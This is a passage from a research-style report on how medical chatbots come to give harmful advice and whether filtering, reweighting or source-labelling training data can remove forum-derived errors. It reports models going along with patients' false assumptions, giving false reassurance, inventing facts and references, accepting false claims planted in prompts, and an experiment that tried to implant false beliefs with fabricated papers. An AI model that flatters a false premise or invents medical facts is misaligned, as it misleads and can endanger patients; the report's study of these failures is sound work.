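Even the shared failures are weak evidence of a common source in the training text. Some questions, such as what to do about bleeding in pregnancy, are harder to answer safely. One physician also judged all four answers to a question, so a strict physician would have failed all four.

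### False premises

The best evidence about what causes models' errors comes from questions based on false assumptions. Sambara and colleagues tested five models on 100 such questions from the r/AskDocs set they had collected. They measured whether the model addressed at least one false assumption, and whether it still gave the information the patient had asked for. For the woman on insulin who asked about a splinter, any instructions for removing it counted as going along with the assumption.

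They then repeated the test with different prompts. One listed the false assumptions that the clinician had corrected, and another included five passages retrieved from medical sources.

| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Went along with it | Went along with it, given the list | Went along with it, given retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% | 49% |
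| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% | 52% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% | 43% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% | 63% |

If a model gave unsafe instructions only because it had absorbed a false belief, the list should have prevented them. But GPT-5 still answered as if the assumption were true in 60% of cases, more than four fifths of its original rate. For Claude Opus 4.5 and the three open models, the list cut the rate by between about two fifths and a half. So failing to notice the false assumption explains part of the behaviour, but a large part has another cause.

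Sambara and colleagues suspect that post-training is the cause. Developers train models to be helpful, which usually means answering the question asked, and users may give low ratings when a model declines to answer it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* also distinguishes this problem from missing knowledge, since such training changes how a model responds without teaching it new facts.

Training text could still contribute by teaching a model to answer the question as asked, even if the model learns no particular false claim. Many forum replies do this, including the one about the cream. But a model could equally learn the habit from textbooks, customer service pages and post-training examples, which mostly pair questions with direct answers.

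An answer that described how to remove the splinter counted against GPT-5 even if it also recommended emergency care, so the 73% is not a rate of dangerous advice. But the warning may not be enough. Of ten reviewed answers in which GPT-5 addressed the false assumption, three did so in 5% or less of their length.

Only 1,103 of these questions were also found among 33,090 usable exchanges, or 3.3%. If GPT-5 accepted the false assumption in 73% of them, that would affect about 2.4% of r/AskDocs questions. The test can't show that forums handle such questions better, because it included only exchanges in which a clinician had corrected the assumption. A fair comparison would also include threads where every reply accepted the assumption.

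### Missed alarm symptoms

Some missed warnings could come from ordinary web text. When Draelos and colleagues asked Llama why someone's bowel habits had suddenly changed, it suggested diet, stress, travel and infection but did not mention cancer or bleeding. People on forums often give the same harmless explanations, which are usually right. A model that reproduced the most common explanations would miss the rare serious one, even if all its training text was accurate.

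Chatbots also make errors because they don't ask for information they need, such as how far along a pregnancy is. This was the most common problem in that study. GPT-4o gave advice on sciatica in pregnancy without considering that the back pain might be early labour. A midwife would probably ask a few questions first, but the chatbots almost always answered immediately.

The asthma errors in the triage test don't resemble forum advice. ChatGPT Health often treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The observation was correct, but the tool seems to have given it too much weight, because the patient's breathing test and blood results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. Forum members rarely discuss blood carbon dioxide levels, so the tool is unlikely to have been repeating one of their replies.

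One of the study's reviewers suggested that models do worse at the extremes because the training text contains few extreme cases, and Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted this as a possibility. If that is the cause, removing bad text wouldn't fix the errors. But stroke and anaphylaxis are extreme too, and the tool got all of those cases right. Perhaps this is because web pages nearly always tell people with those conditions to call an ambulance, whereas the right advice for asthma depends on how the attack develops.

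Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that misleading cues in the prompt could change the recommendation. In cases where two neighbouring levels of urgency were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when the prompt included a cue such as false reassurance, compared with 3.3% without one. In clear-cut cases, the cue had no significant effect on how often the tool underestimated the urgency. A patient who writes "my wife says it's just piles" could therefore get a less urgent recommendation for reasons unrelated to forum text.

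Faults in the product itself can also cause missed warnings. ChatGPT Health can show a message directing people to crisis support. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the message appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included lab results and vital signs. Bad advice in the training text doesn't explain this difference well, because the patient's suicidal thoughts were the same in both versions.

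### Home remedies

Harmful home remedies are the errors most plausibly inherited from training text. When a user asked how to remove crust from eyelashes, Llama recommended putting diluted tea tree oil on the eyelids, which can damage the eye. The user hadn't mentioned tea tree oil, so such a specific idea probably came from the model's training text. That text could have been a forum post, but Jia and colleagues traced disputed claims most often to commercial sites and blogs.

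A Google AI Overview included the advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which its cited pages did not support. This is another good candidate for an inherited error, since parents have long passed the advice on to one another. But it may be just as common on old medical pages as on forums.

Some bad medical advice would be sound for a different patient. Several chatbots suggested giving water to infants, which can kill young babies but is normal advice for older children. Deleting false statements from a corpus wouldn't prevent this error, because "give your child plenty of water" is usually correct.

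An audit in *BMJ Open* found that 49.6% of chatbot answers about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance were problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*). The researchers chose all five subjects because they attract misinformation. High error rates on them are what one would expect if models inherited popular errors, but with no other subjects for comparison, the audit doesn't show that chatbots do worse on these.

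In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) compared accuracy across topics by having seven models, including GPT-4.1 and several small open ones, classify 9,088 public health claims as true or false. The best models were wrong about 28% of the time and the worst 44%. They were most accurate on COVID-19 and least accurate on general health. Garg and Fetzer suggest that this is partly because developers tuned models heavily against COVID-19 myths and partly because of differences in training text, but they tested neither explanation. If they are right about the tuning, popular errors remain mainly on topics where developers haven't looked for them.

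### Invented facts

Models also make errors that weren't in their training text. The clearest example is a made-up journal reference. This probably happens because pretraining rewards plausible text, and an author, title and year can look plausible even if no such article exists. There is no bad document to remove in these cases, but better training text might help indirectly by leaving fewer gaps in the model's knowledge.

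It is much harder to tell whether a model invented an ordinary false statement or inherited it from its training text. Flan T5 probably invented its explanation of microchips in vaccines, but outsiders can't check the training text of GPT-5 or Gemini in the same way.

When someone is harmed after consulting a chatbot, even the chatbot's answer may be unavailable. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and was later hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him. It may have invented the substitution or repeated it from a page about some other use, or he may have misunderstood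 a correct answer.

DeVerna and colleagues argue that outsiders can't see such cases because the only record is on the company's servers. About a third of American adults had used AI for health information or advice by March 2026, but nobody outside the companies can say which kinds of error these users encounter most often.

### Forum advice that arrives through search

Even if a developer removed every forum page from the training corpus, a chatbot with web access could still find the thread about bleeding and repeat the advice about the cream. To prevent this, the developer would have to change which pages the system retrieves or how the model treats them.

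Reddit Answers, the tool that suggested heroin to people interested in pain management, is the clearest documented case of this problem. It can't exclude forum pages, because it is meant to use members' posts. General chatbots cite forums much less often. In the test of mental health questions, social media, forums and video sites made up only 3.0% of citations, but at that rate about 26% of answers citing ten pages would include at least one of these sites (1 − 0.97^10).

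The model's answer then depends on whether it accepts the page's claims. A study by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* offers some evidence on this, because it put false medical claims directly into models' prompts. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts. Some contained conversations from forums and social media, others contained real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, and the rest used simulated cases.

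The models tested accepted false medical claims in 32% of cases overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), but the rate was almost 47% for hospital notes and 9% for Reddit posts. Models therefore seem fairly sceptical of forum text, or at least of the claims people make there.

The study can't fully separate these two explanations, because the false claims differed between sources. The researchers wrote the false recommendations in the hospital notes, while the forum conversations appear to have contained misinformation already in circulation. A model's training data may have included rebuttals of a familiar myth but not of a newly invented instruction. Putting the same false claim into both a Reddit post and a hospital note would show how much the source matters.

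Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted more false claims when the prompt appealed to an authority or warned of a chain of bad consequences. So a forum post that begins "my consultant told me" might be more persuasive than the 9% suggests. Models also varied widely in susceptibility. GPT-4o was among the least affected, and models tuned for medicine did worse than general ones, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

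Retrieving better pages doesn't solve everything either. When Sambara and colleagues supplied passages from medical sources, GPT-5 accepted false assumptions slightly less often, but it also addressed them less often, in 75% of cases rather than 88%. An accurate passage about removing splinters can still lead the model to overlook the patient's diabetes.

In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Girish Nadkarni, who co-wrote the *Lancet Digital Health* study, argues for safeguards that check medical claims before a system presents them as fact. Such a check could catch a false claim whether it came from training or from a page the system had just retrieved. It would be less useful against advice like "no need to bother a doctor", which contains no general medical claim to look up.

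## Does filtering the training data remove the errors?

Filtering can stop a model from learning a subject, but nobody seems to have tested whether it can remove wrong medical advice while keeping sound advice. Experiments so far have removed either a whole topic or text that was unsafe in some broader way. Developers' usual filters would probably miss the reply about the cream, because little in its wording shows that it is wrong.

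### From whole sites to single claims

The crudest filter blocks whole websites. Blocking the forum would remove the reply about the cream from the training data, along with the physician's correction and every other thread on the site. It would leave in most of the documents behind well-known medical myths, which Jia and colleagues traced mainly to other kinds of site. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that blocking sites or matching keywords can exclude a large amount of text by mistake.

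To build the web corpus C4, its developers took a copy of the web from April 2019 and discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that this step alone removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The discarded pages were therefore about three times as long as the rest on average, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Long forum threads are at the same risk, since swearing in one member's post can remove the whole thread, including other members' advice.

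C4's developers also discarded pages with fewer than five sentences. The reply about the cream has three, so it would fail this test as a separate page but pass as part of the thread. Neither result depends on whether the reply is medically correct.

Quality filters such as FineWeb-Edu and DCLM are more precise. Each uses a small classifier that has to rely on features of the text, such as complete sentences, clear explanations and a tidy layout. The classifier contains little medical knowledge and can't look up whether sitting on cold stone causes piles.

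A fluent wrong reply can therefore score higher than a correct one such as "Get that checked today." The DCLM filter might even favour the wrong reply, because its examples of good text include Reddit posts. Style and accuracy are probably somewhat correlated, since careful publishers tend to write clearly. But within a single thread, where everyone writes casually, style does little to distinguish the physician's advice from the layman's.

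Safety filters screen for particular kinds of unwanted content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for duplicates, personal information and sexual content in its pretraining data. It mentions no check of medical accuracy, although it promises future filters for "individual harms". The reply about the cream is polite, anonymous and free of sexual content, so it would pass these filters.

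A topic classifier labels texts by subject. It would label both the layman's reply and the physician's as medical, so removing everything with that label would delete both. The classifier could still help choose which pages to check more closely.

The most precise filter checks single claims. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) included 27 studies on misinformation. Some of the datasets it lists, such as SciFact and HealthVer, pair a claim with scientific articles and record whether the articles support it, refute it or do neither. Much of this work concerns COVID-19, even though the review left out 112 papers that overlapped with others, including many on COVID-19 misinformation.

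A filter that checks claims might find no support for the theory about cold stone, but it would have no claim to check in "No need to bother a doctor". It could delete the harmless mistake and keep the dangerous advice. To do better, it would also need to read the question, which is impossible if the developer has already split the thread into separate comments. Jia and colleagues say that methods for finding subtle medical claims in training text are under-explored.

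### How much sound advice a filter removes

Even a fairly accurate filter can remove more acceptable replies than harmful ones, because harmful replies are rare. Suppose 44 of a forum's 1,000 replies are harmful, the same rate as on the Polish stomach and bowel forum, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It removes 39.6 harmful replies (44 × 0.9) and 47.8 others (956 × 0.05). The harmful share still falls from 4.4% to about 0.5%.

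Many developers would accept losing 5% of the acceptable replies to remove 90% of the harmful ones. But both percentages are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Harmful replies caught | Other replies wrongly flagged | Replies removed (of 1,000) | Removed replies that were harmful | Harmful share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 49 | 81% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 87 | 45% | 0.5% |
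| 50% | 5% | 70 | 32% | 2.4% |
| 72% | 28% | 299 | 11% | 1.8% |

Published accuracy figures for detecting health misinformation range from nearly perfect to poor, and none of those covered so far comes from rating individual forum replies for harm. The dermatology classifiers that scored 95% to 100% recognised the topics of tanning and essential oils, not bad advice about them. The best models in Garg and Fetzer's test misclassified about 28% of public health claims. A filter with that error rate on both harmful and acceptable replies would delete three replies in ten, and almost nine tenths of the deleted replies would be acceptable (last row of the table).

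Those claims were short statements, and newer models may judge them better. Forum replies could be harder to judge, though, because whether the advice is right depends so much on the asker's symptoms.

When harmful advice is rarer, more of what the same filter deletes is harmless. Harmful forum advice makes up an estimated 0.4% of all health text in a web corpus. The classifier catches 90% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a developer ran it over all of that health text, and nothing else in the text were harmful, only about 7% of the deleted documents would be harmful. It would make more sense to filter forums separately, or to use a strict classifier only on threads that mention an alarm symptom.

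A filter will probably miss subtle errors more often than obvious ones. Advice to drink bleach is easy to catch, but false reassurance reads much like the reassurance that most people with minor complaints should get. In the fine-tuning experiments, such subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

The filter could still leave many errors. If it missed a tenth of the harmful forum advice in a pretraining corpus, the remaining advice would make up an estimated 0.002% of the text. That is twice the share that false articles made up in the vaccine experiment, though the advice would be spread over far more subjects.

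### Removing a whole subject

Filtering has worked best when the aim was to remove everything about a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They compiled 6,178 technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in pretraining and 9.4% of those in a shorter stage afterwards. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

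The unfiltered model answered 43.0% of the multiple-choice questions about the subject correctly, and the filtered one 35.4%. Guessing would give 25%. In a harder version, where the models couldn't compare the options, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. The average score on general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. Even the most elaborate version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

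The filter achieved this despite being imprecise. On test documents, the word list caught 98% of the target material, but between 42% and 56% of what it flagged was other material. The developers accepted this because they wanted the model to know nothing about the subject and did not mind losing some neighbouring text.

People will ask a medical chatbot about rectal bleeding whether or not its training data covered the subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from FineWeb-Edu, either by deleting whole documents or by blocking out only the medical words and phrases, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on the result. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

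The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at subjects far from medicine. Rathi and Radford also gave the models health questions that people often type into search engines, and had another language model grade the answers. Models whose training data had been filtered word by word scored 10 to 20 times lower for correctness than an unfiltered model. Deleting whole documents had a smaller effect.

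The filtered models kept answering medical questions. One model's answer called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease, and another's described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Removing text about a subject can thus replace inherited errors with invented ones, unless the developer also trains the model to decline. After the same refusal training, models trained without the medical words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. A refusal that sent the man with three weeks of bleeding to a doctor would be the right answer, but a refusal would be much less useful to someone who asked how to care for a minor burn.

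The classifiers in this study were good, but they had an easier job than judging advice. Their accuracy is given as an F1 score, which combines precision (*P*, the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (*R*, the share of target items found):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The document classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 at separating medical text from other text, and the word-level one scored 0.89. The hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others would score 0.60, because its precision is 45%. F1 depends on how common the target is, so a score on one collection of text doesn't predict the score on another.

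Rathi and Radford found that an inaccurate classifier can still work if the developer sets it to flag more text and trains a large enough model on the rest. Flagging more text is useful for removing a whole subject, but using it to remove errors within a subject would delete even more sound advice.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried the reverse of filtering. They had a language model write false versions of scientific papers and added them to the training data, hoping to replace true knowledge with false beliefs. It didn't work, and further training on the false papers often improved the filtered models' scores on the real subject. They suspect that errors invented separately for each paper didn't give the models a coherent false belief, and that the papers still taught them enough about biology to guess well.

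This fits the earlier evidence that varied mistakes do less damage than shared ones. If the same is true of forums, a developer would gain more by thoroughly removing a few popular errors than by trying to catch every odd theory.

The experiment also confirmed that filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using text it is given later, such as a page found through search. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it and did well.

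### Removing only unsafe text

The results are less encouraging for removing only the unsafe text, which seems closer to what a medical filter would need to do. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) graded web pages for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of these pages, gave them the usual safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. Harmless fine-tuning of this kind tends to weaken safety training. Finally, they counted how often the models complied with harmful requests.

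| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and reworded versions of less safe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, with lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The strict filter also removed a lot of ordinary material on sensitive subjects, and that loss of variety may have contributed. Adding warning markers to unsafe passages, and steering the model away from text that would get one, reduced the rate to 8.4%.

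The largest improvements came from new text that explained or rejected the harmful material. A medical version might rewrite the reply about the cream as a page explaining that bleeding is often due to piles, but that three weeks of it needs an examination. Someone would still have to find the bad replies, and the rewriting model's medical advice would have to be accurate, or it could repeat the forum's error in better prose.

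The experiment measured willingness to help with harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or violence. It doesn't show that removing wrong medical advice from the training data would make a model more likely to give such advice.

### When toxic text made a model easier to correct

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 and deliberately mixed in posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant while raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern linked to toxicity as it generates text.

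The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for text that the models wrote in response to prompts about minority groups.

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
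| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the other model before correction but less toxic after every kind of correction. Strong steering also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so weak steering offers a fairer comparison. With weak steering, the two models predicted ordinary text about equally well, and the one trained partly on 4chan was less than half as toxic. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

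Li and colleagues explain this by how clearly a model represents toxicity. A model that has seen few toxic examples may store the concept mixed up with others, so suppressing toxicity disturbs unrelated abilities. With more examples, the concept becomes easier to isolate. Tests of the models' internal activity supported this, because toxicity was easier to detect in the model trained on 4chan.

However, C4 had already been filtered using a list of bad words, so the comparison started from unusually clean text. A corpus that already contains some abuse might gain less from more of it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) also suggests this, as it found a fairly small drawback to filtering. Removing the most toxic 9% of the Pile reduced a model's toxic output by about 18%, while its ability to recognise toxicity fell by only about 1%.

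Wrong medical advice seems unlikely to have the same benefit. An insult is usually recognisable from its words, so a model can learn what insults have in common. But "No need to bother a doctor" is good advice about a paper cut and dangerous advice about three weeks of bleeding. A model can also avoid being toxic by rephrasing, but it can't correct an error without knowing the right answer.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar distinction to explain why their filter worked when safety filters had mixed results. A model can show a tendency such as toxicity without precise knowledge, but a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents. They speculate that filtering works better on facts than on tendencies.

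Bad medical advice includes both false claims and harmful tendencies. The theory about cold stone is a false claim, and if few documents mention it, removing them might well remove the belief. Playing down symptoms is more of a tendency, and a model might need examples of false reassurance to learn to avoid it. A model may also be able to represent truthfulness as a general concept, since researchers first developed steering to reduce false statements. Repeating the experiment with wrong medical replies in place of 4chan posts would show whether bad medical advice is more like a false claim or a tendency.

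### What disappears with the errors

The acceptable text that a filter deletes is also a skewed sample. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. Jia and colleagues note that some of the clusters of text it removed were about health.

Filters of this kind probably remove more from forums than from most health sites, because people use forums to discuss things they would be embarrassed to say aloud. A filter for sexual content could misclassify a question about a genital rash as pornography. If a filter's list of bad words includes crude names for the anus, it will delete threads about piles in which people describe their symptoms as they would to a friend. The model would then learn about piles mostly from leaflets and research papers, and might be worse at understanding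 questions about them in everyday language. Forums supply over half of the documents for a few everyday terms, so the loss could be large on some subjects.

Filters for dangerous subjects can also delete useful medical text. The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed a paper on the causes of Crohn's disease, a study of patients with hepatitis B and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. It also removed a question about protecting software code and an article about oil prices that mentioned COVID-19. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to reduce such mistakes. General test scores hardly fell after filtering, but losing a few hundred good pages about one disease would barely change the score on a benchmark that covers dozens of subjects.

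Filtering is especially likely to remove useful information about rare and untreatable illnesses. On the Dutch board for people with ALS, a filter that removed every post the pharmacist found disputable would delete about half of the informative posts. Some of those posts presumably described what it is like to live with the disease, which clinical papers rarely do in detail. A classifier trained on common illnesses might also flag correct advice about a rare one because it differs from the usual advice.

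Filters can delete refutations as well, because a page that debunks a claim has to mention it. Suppose *s* documents support a claim and *a* documents oppose it. A filter removes a share *c* of the supporting documents and a share *f* of the opposing ones. The new supporting ratio is

*s*(1 − *c*) / (*s*(1 − *c*) + *a*(1 − *f*))

The open corpus Dolma has about 330 documents that support the claim that magnets help arthritis and 170 that oppose it, so 66% of these documents support it. A filter that removes 80% of the supporting documents and 20% of the opposing ones lowers that share to 33%. If it removes 80% of both, as a search for the word "magnet" might, the share stays at 66% and the model has less to learn from. If it removes 50% of the supporting documents and 80% of the opposing ones, the share rises to 83%, which would probably make the model more likely to endorse magnets even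 though the filter deleted 165 wrong documents.

This could easily happen on a forum. The reply about the cream never mentions cancer or any other danger. A physician explaining why bleeding needs an examination may mention both cancer and the mistaken belief that piles are always the cause. A classifier that looks for alarming words or false claims could therefore flag the physician's reply first.

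One method Rathi and Radford used might avoid some of these losses. They left medical words in the text but excluded them from the training penalty, so the model read them without learning to predict them. A developer could do the same with the reply about the cream and train normally on the rest of the thread. The model would then learn to write the physician's correction after reading the bad advice, without learning to write the bad advice itself. Rathi and Radford tested this only for removing medicine as a subject, and a developer would still have to know which of the two replies was wrong.

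## Can weighting, labelling or later training do better than removal?

Weighting, labelling and rewriting can keep useful forum text that a filter would delete, but little direct evidence shows that they reduce wrong medical advice. Researchers have mostly tested them on made-up facts, toxic text or general knowledge. Training a model on clinicians' ratings could correct its answers, but related experiments suggest that such training often suppresses bad behaviour without removing it.

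### Making some sources count for more

Weighting means showing a model some sources more often than others. Suppose 100 documents in a corpus take a side on whether magnets help arthritis: 80 forum posts, 5 encyclopedia entries and 15 journal articles. The developer uses only half of the forum posts, and repeats each encyclopedia entry four times and each journal article twice.

| Source | For | Against | Weight | For, weighted | Against, weighted |
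|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 48 | 32 | 0.5 | 24 | 16 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Journal articles | 3 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | | 30 | 60 |

The supporting ratio falls from 51% to 30/90, or 33%. Removing the forum posts would lower it to 3/20, or 15%, but it would also discard the 32 posts that argue against magnets.

Weighting, like removal, can backfire on claims that forum members dispute more often than commercial sites and blogs do, so a developer would have to check its effect on each claim.

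A weight also applies to the whole source, so halving the weight of the forum with the thread about bleeding halves the influence of the physician's correction as well as that of the reply about the cream.

### Choosing the mixture by experiment

Wettig and colleagues, who sorted web pages by topic and format, also looked for the best mixture of those pages for training. They trained 512 tiny models on different random mixtures and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to two tests. MMLU has exam questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict a mixture's result from the share of each kind of page in it, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted result.

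As before, the last row is an estimate from the health and forum shares.

| Share of tokens | Original corpus | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Health forum text (estimate) | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

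A developer who chose training data only to improve MMLU scores would use about five times as much health forum text as one who chose it only to improve HellaSwag scores, and neither would have considered whether the advice was right.

The mixture for both tests raised the average score of a model with about a billion parameters from 51.6% to 54.6% on nine general benchmarks. None of the nine is specifically medical, though MMLU includes some medical questions in a score that also covers law, history and other subjects. Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that topics and formats don't capture factual errors, and think scoring individual documents might capture them better.

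The same procedure could use medical questions as its target, but it isn't clear whether anyone has tried this. Training the 512 small models took only about 360 hours on a modern graphics processor. But each model had just 50 million parameters, so they may perform too poorly on medical questions to show which mixture is best for training.

### Votes as weights

In 2019, OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the training text for its model GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe the resulting corpus, WebText, as millions of web pages. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI collected pages linked up to December 2017 in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. A post starts with one point, so two more upvotes than downvotes were enough.

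The GPT-2 paper, as quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*, describes the score as a sign that users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". For health pages, those are very different qualities. The votes selected linked pages, so a shop selling a remedy for piles could have entered WebText this way, but the thread about bleeding wouldn't have unless another post linked to it.

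Later datasets use votes to compare replies. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,563 pairs of replies from 18 subreddits. r/AskDocs is one of them and supplies 7,219 pairs, or 1.9%. A reply counts as preferred if it came later than the other and still has a higher score. This allows for the head start that early replies get. (One line of the documentation gives the order the wrong way round, but the rest of it and the data fields agree on this rule.)

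The timing rule would keep the invented thread out of the dataset, because the reply about the cream came first. Other developers have used simpler rules. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes 1.1 million Reddit pairs in which the reply with more upvotes counted as better, with no stated rule about timing. For *WorldPM* (2025), researchers drew two random replies with different net votes from each thread on Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange. Under either approach, a model trained on the thread could learn that the cream is the better answer.

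*VPO* (2024) describes a method that also uses the number of votes to set how strongly the model should prefer one reply over another. The cream reply has a score of 39 and the examination reply has 7, including the point each received automatically. If the target were each reply's share of the total, the model would learn to prefer the cream reply with a probability of 39/46, or 85%.

Even with its timing rule, the Stanford dataset is not a good sample of medical questions. It includes only posts with a score of at least 10, far above the average on r/medical_advice. It also leaves out posts marked adults-only, which probably include some questions about embarrassing symptoms. The data fields don't include clinicians' tags, but someone could look the tags up using the comment identifiers provided.

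Stanford warns in the dataset's documentation that the preferred reply is "not necessarily the more factual one", and that a visible high score attracts further votes. Researchers still train on it, for example in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

### What a model learns from voted pairs

Developers often use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

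1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the labels. Suppose each pair in a set contains one sound and one harmful reply, and voters preferred the sound one in a share *q* of the pairs. If the reward model can detect no other difference between the two kinds of reply, the sound reply will end up scoring log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) higher. This gap is 0.41 if *q* is 60%, zero if *q* is 50%, and −0.41 if *q* is 40%, in which case the harmful reply scores higher.

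The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well, which can turn a slight preference into a consistent one. At a *q* of 40%, a system that always picks the higher-scoring of two answers would pick the harmful one every time, although voters chose it only 60% of the time.

Sound and harmful replies also differ in tone and length, and a reward model will use whatever predicts votes. If voters like reassurance, it will reward reassurance. Models trained on the Stanford data predicted which reply voters preferred about 72% to 73% of the time. Votes therefore follow patterns that a model can learn, but we can't tell from that figure whether those patterns include accuracy. The evidence from forums suggests that votes are at best weakly related to accuracy.

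Clinicians could relabel the r/AskDocs pairs in fairly little time. At two minutes a pair, one clinician would need about 240 hours to label all 7,219, and three working independently would need about 720 hours in total. They could also mark both replies as unsafe, which a comparison of votes can't show. But their labels wouldn't be perfect, since clinicians often disagree.

Preferring replies tagged as coming from verified clinicians over those from laypeople would take less work, but it would help only if the tagged replies are more accurate.

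### Telling the model where text came from

Source labelling keeps each document but puts a marker before it, such as the website's address. The model learns what text to expect after each marker. In the earlier illustration, a model without labels would learn that 4.8% of the text about bleeding told the asker to wait. With labels, it could learn that the share was 30% on forums and 2% elsewhere, and the developer could have it answer as it would after a non-forum label.

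There is some evidence that labels also affect how much a model learns from each source. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts they stored. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token before every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2. The models were given no explanation of the token, so they must have learned during training to prioritise the text after it.

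However, this junk was useless text, not false claims about the people in the useful biographies. A forum that repeats "it's just piles" in thousands of threads gives a model something consistent to learn, so the model might treat the forum as a rich source of information.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested reliability more directly. The researchers invented aliases for famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who each alias meant. One random tag always came before true statements, and another always came before false ones. The training data also included questions and answers about the aliases, from which the model could learn which tag to trust. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new tagged statements without any questions, and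 it learned more from those with the reliable tag.

The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it was greater in larger models. But when the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, a result they couldn't explain.

In another version, one tag marked mostly true statements and the other mostly false ones, with some exceptions. When the tags still predicted accuracy well, the model absorbed false statements with the good tag more than true statements with the bad one. If forum text works the same way, labelling clinicians' replies could make a physician's rare mistake more damaging than a layperson's.

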